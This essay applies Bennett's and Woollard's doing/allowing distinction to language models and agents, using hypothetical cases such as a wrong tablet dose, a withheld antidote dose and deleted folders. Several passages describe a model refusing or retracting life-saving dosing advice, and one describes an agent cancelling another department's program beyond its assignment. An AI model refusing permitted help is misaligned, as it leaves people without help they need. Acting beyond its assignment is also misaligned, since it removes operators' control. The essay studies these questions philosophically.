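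Losing the folder is a doing if we draw the square just before the third call, because very few sequences of outputs would schedule the deletion and leave it in place. It becomes an allowing just after that call, when nearly all sequences would leave the deletion in place. Once the folder has gone for good, there is no loss left to classify. For the whole task, the loss is a doing, because the share of sequences that schedule the deletion without cancelling it can't be larger than the share that schedule it.

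The same thing can happen within one reply. If the woman reads to the end before giving her father any tablets, the model can still correct "four" after writing it. Writing "four" is a doing, and failing to correct it is an allowing.

It is better to draw a square from each point in the task, and to count the harm as the model's doing if it is a doing from any of them. Bennett drew the square for Stayback at the last useful moment. If we always did that, the payroll deletion would be only an allowing, because the model's last chance to prevent it was to cancel it. John, too, would only be allowing the harm if he pushed the vehicle and then failed to stop it with a rock.

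This rule has a drawback. Suppose the model tells the poisoned farmer to take two vials of the antidote, then adds "Ignore that, I can't give dosing advice", and he obeys and dies. If we start the square just before the retraction, nearly all continuations would have left the correct dose in place, so retracting it is a doing. If we start it at the beginning of the reply, nearly all strings would have left him without the dose, so the model allowed his death. The second verdict seems more natural. Someone who throws a rope to a drowning man and pulls it back before he can reach it leaves him no worse off than if she had never thrown it, although many people would still think worse of her than if she had done nothing.

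The starting point also affects the disagreement between Bennett and McMahan about a model that raises an emergency alert and then cancels it. Cancelling the alert is a doing if the square starts when the alert is already active. If the square starts before the model raises the alert, and nobody else would have raised one, the model allows the executive's death, as McMahan would say.

We can't avoid these choices by always using the whole task. Suppose the operator allows 100 calls at each step, and one of them deletes the payroll folder. Only 1 per cent of the options at a single step delete the folder, but 39 per cent of the possible 50-step sequences do, and 99.3 per cent of the possible 500-step sequences. A deletion that was a doing in a short task would be an allowing in a long one, as with "HALT" in the greenhouse log. Woollard's interval can't be arbitrarily long either. If someone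 spends years in a small room with an alarm button, most of the ways she could move may involve pressing it.

A square that covers a longer stretch of output also has to include the responses of tools and people, because the model's fifth call may depend on the result of its fourth. If every call has a definite result, a full list of the model's outputs still determines what happens, so each point in the square can be one list. If a clerk has to approve some of the calls, the list may determine only how likely the harm is.

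Researchers can restart tasks as well as texts if they can restore the files and programs to an earlier state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this to train programming agents. Agents trained by trying one alternative at each of four steps solved 36.2 per cent of 500 test problems, compared with 35.0 per cent when all four alternatives came from one step. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. The results measure programming success, not harm, but researchers could use a similar method to find which tool call made an agent likely to delete a database.

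### Yesterday's wrong dose

On Monday, a model tells a woman to give her father four tablets a day, starting on Wednesday. On Tuesday she returns to the same conversation to ask how to book him an eye test. The model receives Monday's messages along with her question. It explains how to book the test but doesn't correct the dose, and by Thursday her father is in hospital.

By string count, Monday's reply is a doing and Tuesday's is an allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, Poisoner, in its discussion of work by Persson and Hanna. In the morning, Agent puts poison in a teapot from which someone drinks every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him. Hanna points out that if Agent doesn't warn him, she fails to prevent her earlier conduct from constituting a killing, but this failure isn't itself a killing.

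Hanna uses two comparisons to argue that Agent's failure to warn the man is neither like doing harm nor like merely allowing it. First, suppose Agent can either warn the man or save five other people from drowning. It seems she must warn the man, even though someone choosing only between allowing one death and allowing five should normally prevent the five. Failing to warn him therefore seems harder to justify than merely letting him die.

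Second, suppose five people are about to drink from the teapot, and Agent can warn them only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain path. Driving over the person seems wrong. But someone who had to choose between killing one person and killing five should kill the one. So if failing to warn the five were equivalent to killing them, Agent should drive over the person on the path.

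Persson doubts that we can justify giving this kind of failure a status of its own. One possible justification is that what an agent does now has special importance, but he finds it mysterious why the present should matter so much. Another is that an agent should be especially concerned about harm from her own agency. He thinks this has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence", because it gives her own victims priority over everyone else's.

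Persson raises a related problem with a case called Spasm. Agent feels a spasm starting in her finger, which will pull a trigger and kill Vic unless she suppresses it. If she doesn't, Persson says, she lets herself kill him. He argues that it can't matter morally whether the danger comes from inside her body or outside it. Bennett's test counts Vic's death as a doing, because few of the ways Agent could move would pull the trigger. The test therefore doesn't distinguish letting the spasm happen from deliberately squeezing the trigger.

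The test does better with the tablets, because it can record that the model was relevant to the harm in two ways at two times. This fits Charlotte Franziska Unruh's suggestion that cases of letting oneself do harm belong to a larger group in which an agent contributes to a harm in more than one way. She thinks such cases are common. For example, people who have already emitted carbon dioxide must decide whether to reduce the damage it will do to future generations.

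But any special connection between the two contributions makes no difference to the test's verdict. Suppose another company's model takes over the conversation on Tuesday, receives the same messages and gives the same answer about the eye test. The same share of its outputs would leave the dose uncorrected, so it also allows the harm. In Tuesday's square, the wrong dose is part of the surroundings, like the slope in the vehicle stories, whoever put it there. If Hanna is right, the model that made the mistake may have a stronger reason to correct it than the model that inherited it, but we would have to add that reason to Bennett's account.

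If we draw one square for both days, the harm is a doing for the model that gave the wrong dose. But it would also have been a doing if the woman hadn't come back on Tuesday, so the verdict doesn't show that the model missed a chance to correct its mistake.

It may also be unclear whether the mistake was the model's own. If the developer updates the model on Monday night, a different model answers on Tuesday by Harding and Sharadin's definition, because the parameters have changed. The woman may not notice any difference. Whether the model has a special duty to correct the mistake as its own would then depend on an update that has nothing to do with her father's tablets.

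If she starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the model may receive no record of the wrong dose. As with the reservoir code, the model still allows the harm by the count of strings, but its ignorance is an excuse.

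## Does the verdict carry moral weight?

If we treat ignorance as an excuse for allowing a harm, we assume that allowing it needs an excuse. Bennett thought it needs one as much as doing the same harm does. Under his *neutrality thesis*, when someone's conduct has a bad result, whether she did the harm or allowed it makes no moral difference in itself.

Bennett's reason, given briefly in his 1980 lectures, is that a person is no less to blame for a disaster just because most of the other ways they could have behaved would also have led to it. The case of the farmer who died because a model wouldn't tell him the dose shows why this is plausible. Fewer than one in 10⁷⁴ of the strings the model could have produced would have saved him. If the developer doubled the vocabulary by adding tokens the model never uses, that share would become about a million times smaller, but nobody would think any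 better of the refusal.

### From the square to killing and letting die

So far the conclusion covers only Bennett's thin distinction, but most people care about the difference between killing and letting die. To connect the two distinctions, Bennett first sets aside conduct that only slightly raises the chance of a death, and conduct that is both a killing and a letting die, such as cutting a climber's rope or not feeding one's baby. He then makes three comparisons.

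1. Letting someone die is no better than allowing her death in the thin sense. It usually involves further facts, such as that the agent knew what would happen or had some responsibility for her, and these tend to make the conduct worse.
2. Allowing a death in the thin sense is no better than doing something that leads to it. This is the neutrality thesis.
3. Doing something that leads to a death is no better than killing. A killing has no other agent between the conduct and the death, and doesn't depend on a run of coincidences, but neither feature makes it worse.

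It follows that letting die is no better than killing, other things being equal.

Bennett illustrates the point about coincidences with someone who kicks a rock and starts a landslide, which sends a wave down a stream and drowns an angler. In a second version, the landslide starts only because thunder happens to crash at the same moment, and the wave reaches the angler only because a control gate happens to be open. The first case is a killing, and Bennett doubts that the second is, but he doesn't think the coincidences make the kicker's conduct morally better. The kicker may have been unable to predict the death, but that is a separate excuse.

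The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Bennett defends with a claim about reasons. If doing is worse than allowing in itself, it must be worse in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. One matched pair with no moral difference would therefore refute the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shelly Kagan objects that this treats moral factors as amounts to be added up, when they might combine in some other way. Bennett knew that a factor could be thought to matter only in combination with others, but said he had never seen a version of this idea clear enough to discuss.

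Quinn thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but this doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is more blameworthy than an unjustified letting die. He compares this to privacy. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Bennett's remark about blame doesn't apply to this view, but his 1993 version does, because there he says the moral status of conduct can't depend on how many other movements would have had the same result.

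Frances Kamm's example about a runaway trolley is harder for Bennett. The trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it. The model that controls the sluice gates could face the same choice. Floodwater is heading for a campsite with five people in it, and the model could divert it to another campsite with five people. By Bennett's test, diverting the water is a doing and leaving it alone is an allowing. If Bennett is right that this difference has no moral weight, the model might as well toss a coin, and few people would accept that.

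### If we measured the options differently

Bennett admitted in 1993 that his claim seems obvious only because of how he measured the space of possible movements, and that it might be less compelling with another measure.

Measuring options by difficulty is the clearest example. If an outcome took up less of the space of options the harder it was to bring about, then "nearly all her options led to the harm" would mean that the harm was very hard to avoid, which plainly bears on how we should judge her. Bennett speculated that people use different measures in different contexts. If they do, the distinction between doing and allowing might matter sometimes but not always. But he had no rival measure that worked, so he let his conclusion stand.

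Bennett's conclusion that the distinction carries no moral weight is even easier to accept for language models. Applied to them, the test counts the strings a model could have produced, including gibberish, and it is hard to see how the amount of possible gibberish could affect what the model ought to have done.

### Why allowing seems less bad

Bennett still had to explain why most people think letting die is less serious than killing. He explained this by cost, meaning anything that makes conduct unattractive to the person concerned, including pain, difficulty, expense and boredom.

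Allowing is no easier than doing at any given moment, because people are always doing some things and allowing others. While someone writes her name, she may also be allowing a door to slam. But requiring her to do a particular thing limits her to a small share of the movements open to her, all of which may be burdensome, whereas requiring her only to avoid something leaves her nearly all of them, probably including an easy one. Bennett compares this to the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it.

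So it is usually easy to avoid doing harm, while preventing harm often takes a sacrifice. On this explanation, we are lenient towards people who allow harm because avoiding it would usually have demanded more of them. There are exceptions in both directions. Someone may be able to prevent a drowning just by throwing a life preserver, and a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

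### Does helping cost a model anything?

Bennett's explanation doesn't apply well to a language model. Every token takes about the same amount of computing, so stating the right dose takes no more effort than a refusal of the same length.

A small share of the square can also contain plenty of options with no serious drawback. Suppose a person has 30 ways to do something, and each independently has a one in ten chance of having no serious drawback. The chance that all 30 have one is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If a model has 10³⁰ ways to state the dose, and each independently has only a one in a million chance of having no serious drawback, it is practically certain that many will have none.

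The assumption of independence is unrealistic here, because the main drawbacks of a reply come from what it means. For example, a wrong dose is wrong however the reply is worded. But this confirms that the size of the region is the wrong thing to look at, because the model has plenty of wordings to choose from, and any drawback to helping must come from the content.

A model may be unable to find the helpful output. A program that picked tokens at random would need about 10⁷⁴ attempts to produce a reply that saved the farmer. A trained model that knows the dose can write it on the first attempt, but one that doesn't know it is in the same position as the model without the reservoir code. Bennett would count this as ignorance, which excuses conduct differently from cost. We can also test for it, as Gringras did by having a psychiatrist ask for the patient's schedule.

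Longer replies take more computing. A thousand tokens take about a thousand steps, and a model that reasons at length before answering may take many more. But the operator or the user pays for this, and the amount is usually trivial compared with the value of a life.

Another excuse that Bennett discusses is also weaker for models. It is that nobody can help everyone in need, so a person has to choose, and no single stranger has a special claim on her. Bennett thought we feel a stronger obligation when someone's need comes before us in the natural course of events. The farmer's message reached the model that way, and answering him wouldn't normally prevent it from answering the next person.

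The other excuse is that somebody else could have helped. Bennett imagines a circuit that causes an atrocity when current flows through it. It has ten switches, each controlled by a different person. In one version the switches are open and everybody closes theirs, and in the other they are closed and nobody opens theirs. He thinks each of the ten is fully answerable in both versions. Similarly, if ten copies of a model watch a hospital's alarms and each leaves the warning to the others, each allows no less than it would have if it were the only one watching.

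### Risks to other people

Bennett also counted it as a cost if conduct is morally objectionable, and this kind of cost still applies to a model. A model usually can't distinguish between people who send the same message, so its answer to one is in effect an answer to all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people send the farmer's message. Without the antidote, 100 of them would die and 900 would recover, but neither they nor the model can tell who is in which group. The model gets the dose right 95 per cent of the time. The right dose saves anyone who needs it and harms nobody, and a wrong dose kills anyone who takes it.

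| The model's policy | Deaths among the 100 | Deaths among the 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Refuse | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the neutrality thesis is true, the model should answer, because that halves the number of deaths. But by Bennett's test the 45 deaths are doings, since hardly any other strings would have killed those people. The other deaths in the table are allowings. If a death the model does counts *w* times as heavily as one it allows, refusing is better when

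45*w* + 5 > 100

that is, when *w* is greater than about 2.1. Someone who thinks doing harm is three times as hard to justify should therefore want the model to refuse, although twice as many people would die.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a more general version of this worry. Almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, it seems we must be as passive as possible. People can't live like that, but a developer could easily build a chatbot that refuses every request.

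Charlotte Unruh's reply to them would also settle the case of the 1,000 messages. She argues that the constraint against doing harm has special force only when conduct increases someone's risk, judged in advance. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says "does not increase", which seems to be a slip, because her reply would then fail.) Before anyone knows who is in which group, each sender's chance of dying is 10 per cent if the model refuses and 5 per cent if it answers. Answering increases nobody's risk, so on her view the model may answer. This would change if some senders knew they had swallowed very little and the model could ask them.

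### Leaving the assigned task

Helping may also require a model to depart from its instructions. Bennett counted abandoning a project as a loss, and he gave great weight to the long-term commitments that shape a person's life, an idea he took from Bernard Williams. He also thought that people may favour their own interests and those of their families and friends. If they may not, he saw no bearable answer to the charge that letting distant strangers starve makes us as bad as murderers.

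A model working on a company's file server has an assignment, but whether it has commitments in this sense is doubtful. Suppose it notices that another department's clean-up program is about to delete a folder that people still need. The model could cancel the program, but nobody asked it to, and it might have misunderstood what the folder is for.

The neutrality thesis has an awkward consequence for the model. If it may let the folder disappear to stay on task, then, other things being equal, it may also delete the folder when the task requires that. Bennett accepts the same consequence for himself. If protecting his career excuses him from giving someone a benefit, it must equally excuse him, other things being equal, for taking that benefit away. Henry David Thoreau wrote that he probably wouldn't leave his particular calling to save the universe from annihilation, and Bennett answers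 that Thoreau should then also be willing to carry on if his calling is what destroys the universe.

Few operators would agree, but Bennett can reply that operators have practical reasons to keep models within their assignments, because a model that acts outside them makes mistakes nobody has planned for. A rule against interfering with other departments' files would stop the model from deleting the folder or cancelling the program. The rule gives sensible results without assuming that doing is worse than allowing. It is less convincing when the folder contains a hospital's only copy of tonight's drug charts, because an operator would probably want the model at least to tell someone.

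### Protection from being imposed upon

Woollard disagrees with Bennett about the moral weight of the distinction, and two of her cases challenge his explanation directly. In both, Bob will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but he would then die. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road to the hospital, and Bob can get through only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor.

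In either case, Bob would die if he saved Victor. Yet most people think he may leave the rolling boulder alone but may not push the stationary one. Bob's sacrifice would be the same in both cases, so it can't explain this difference. Bennett could only say that the intuition is mistaken, and he did say he was willing to let his argument change his moral views.

Woollard explains the difference in terms of what belongs to whom. For her, something belongs to a person if that person currently has a privileged say over how it is used, so a hired car counts. She describes two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone. The first is *causal imposition*. If Bob pushes the boulder onto Victor, his behaviour affects Victor's body through a chain of events. The second is *normative imposition*. If morality required Bob to put his car in the boulder's path, Victor's needs would determine how Bob's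 car and body were used.

Woollard argues that nothing really belongs to us unless we have some protection both from others damaging it and from having to give it up when others need it more. Victor's body would be common property if others could damage it whenever that did more good than harm, and so would Bob's if he had to give it up whenever someone else needed it more. The prohibition on doing harm protects Victor, and the permission to allow harm protects Bob.

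These protections have limits. Bob's car still belongs to him even if he has to use it to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital and the journey damages it. People may also speak to us without asking permission, even though their speech makes our eardrums vibrate. But Woollard thinks a protection that vanished whenever the stakes were high would exist in name only.

A critic could reply that the argument assumes too much, because our bodies may belong to us only in a weaker sense that gives doing no priority over allowing. Woollard answers that we need both protections to recognise our relationship to our bodies properly. That answer will persuade people who already think Bob may not push the boulder, but it is less clear why it should persuade someone who shares Bennett's doubts.

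### The victim's side and the agent's side

Woollard's prohibition on causal imposition concerns the victim, so it doesn't depend on what kind of thing imposes on them. The father who took four tablets is in hospital because a model's reply led to an effect on his body, and his claim not to be harmed is as strong as it would be if a pharmacist had given the advice.

The permission to allow harm concerns the agent and is much harder to apply to a model. The model has no body, and a company owns the computers it runs on. If morality required the model to tell the farmer the dose, it isn't clear that it would have to use anything of its own to help him.

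Kamm's account of letting die also has two parts. Someone who is let die loses only life that she would have had with the agent's help, and the alternative would have been to interfere with the agent. The first part is true of the farmer, because his survival depended on the model's answer. The second is doubtful for the same reason that Woollard's permission is.

A model's doings therefore remain fully serious, because the victim's protection is intact. Its refusals are less serious, since they take nothing from the farmer that he had independently of the model. But a model's refusal lacks the defence that Bob has for saving himself. The company built the service to answer strangers' questions, which weakens any objection that its computers are being put to someone else's use.

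We also can't simply attach Woollard's moral weight to Bennett's verdicts, because on her account, whether removing a protection is a doing can depend on who owns it, as in the case of the accountant and the village. Suppose a hosting company's model, acting on the company's behalf, deletes a free backup that belongs to the company, and the customer's own disk fails the next day. The loss is a doing under Bennett's test, but seems to be an allowing on Woollard's account. If the customer had paid for the backup, the loss would be a doing on both accounts.

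### Driverless cars and their makers

Kamm made a similar distinction in a 2020 essay on self-driving cars. If a prohibition on doing harm rests on the moral status of victims, she argues, machines can violate it just as people can. If it rests on the agent's personal point of view, it might not apply to machines that have no subjective experiences. Bennett's permission to favour one's own family and projects seems to need such a point of view, so Kamm's argument also casts doubt on whether that permission extends to machines.

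Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) that driverless cars differ from human drivers in ways that affect both how we should apply the distinction between doing and allowing and how much it matters. For the people who design and use the machines, the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet.

Someone who hires a car has the kind of privileged say over its use that Woollard calls belonging. Someone who pays for an hour of a chatbot's time may have a similar claim, in which case a refusal withholds something already set aside for her. Or she may have bought only the answers the company is willing to give. Until there is an accepted view of what she bought, it will be hard to say how serious a refusal is.

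Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, thinks this kind of uncertainty is permanent in some cases. On her account, we decide whether someone did or allowed a harm partly by what we expect of people, meaning both what they usually do and what they ought to do. The distinction carries moral weight because moral considerations helped us draw it. But when expectations differ, there may be no fact about where the line falls.

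Her account would explain why people disagree about the farmer. Someone who expects a chatbot to give doses will see the refusal as a departure from normal service, while someone who expects it to send people to a doctor will not. But her account conflicts with Bennett's requirement that the distinction have no moral content.

### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that bear on refusals, and neither classifies a model's conduct by counting its alternatives.

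The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists a few hard constraints, which are things Claude must never do, whatever anyone tells it. These limit Claude's own conduct without giving it goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help to make a biological weapon, but the constraint doesn't require it to do whatever would prevent someone else from making one. Claude can therefore always obey all the constraints at once by refusing.

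Bennett's square shows why it is easy to obey many prohibitions at once. If ten prohibitions each ruled out one output in 10⁵⁰, together they would rule out at most one in 10⁴⁹, and almost every output would still be allowed. Ten duties to prevent disasters might each require an output from a different tiny part of the square, and then no output could meet them all. Anthropic relies on something close to Bennett's point that it is easier to obey an order not to do something. But it uses the point to keep its rules consistent, and Bennett would say that the point has no bearing on how bad it is to break them.

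Anthropic tells Claude that refusing out of too much caution has real downsides, just as being harmful does. It also separates Claude's special responsibility for not causing harm from stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address, and says Claude's role should put many limits on stepping in. This is close to the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing, and Anthropic gives that distinction moral weight, which Bennett would not.

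Anthropic also says Claude should hold itself to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Bennett's test can class both as doings, since few of the things either locksmith could have done would have led to the burglary. In his argument about killing, Bennett denied that an intervening agent makes any moral difference, citing someone who hires an assassin. That example is persuasive partly because the person who pays an assassin wants the victim dead, whereas the teacher may have had no idea what the student was planning. Bennett could attribute the difference between the locksmiths to knowledge and probability, but Anthropic lists the other person's free choice as a separate consideration.

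OpenAI's August 2025 post *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes an approach that starts from the content of the reply. OpenAI's earlier training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed, which worked badly for questions that could have an innocent or a dangerous purpose. The newer training rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are and penalizes answers that break OpenAI's safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. A model that can't safely answer in full can give general information or suggest a safe alternative.

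This training doesn't depend on whether a reply is a doing or an allowing, but it does treat harmful content and missing help differently. The model is penalized if its reply gives the farmer a dangerous dose in breach of the rules. If the reply only says "I can't help with that", the model misses the reward for being useful, and the score needn't reflect the farmer's death.
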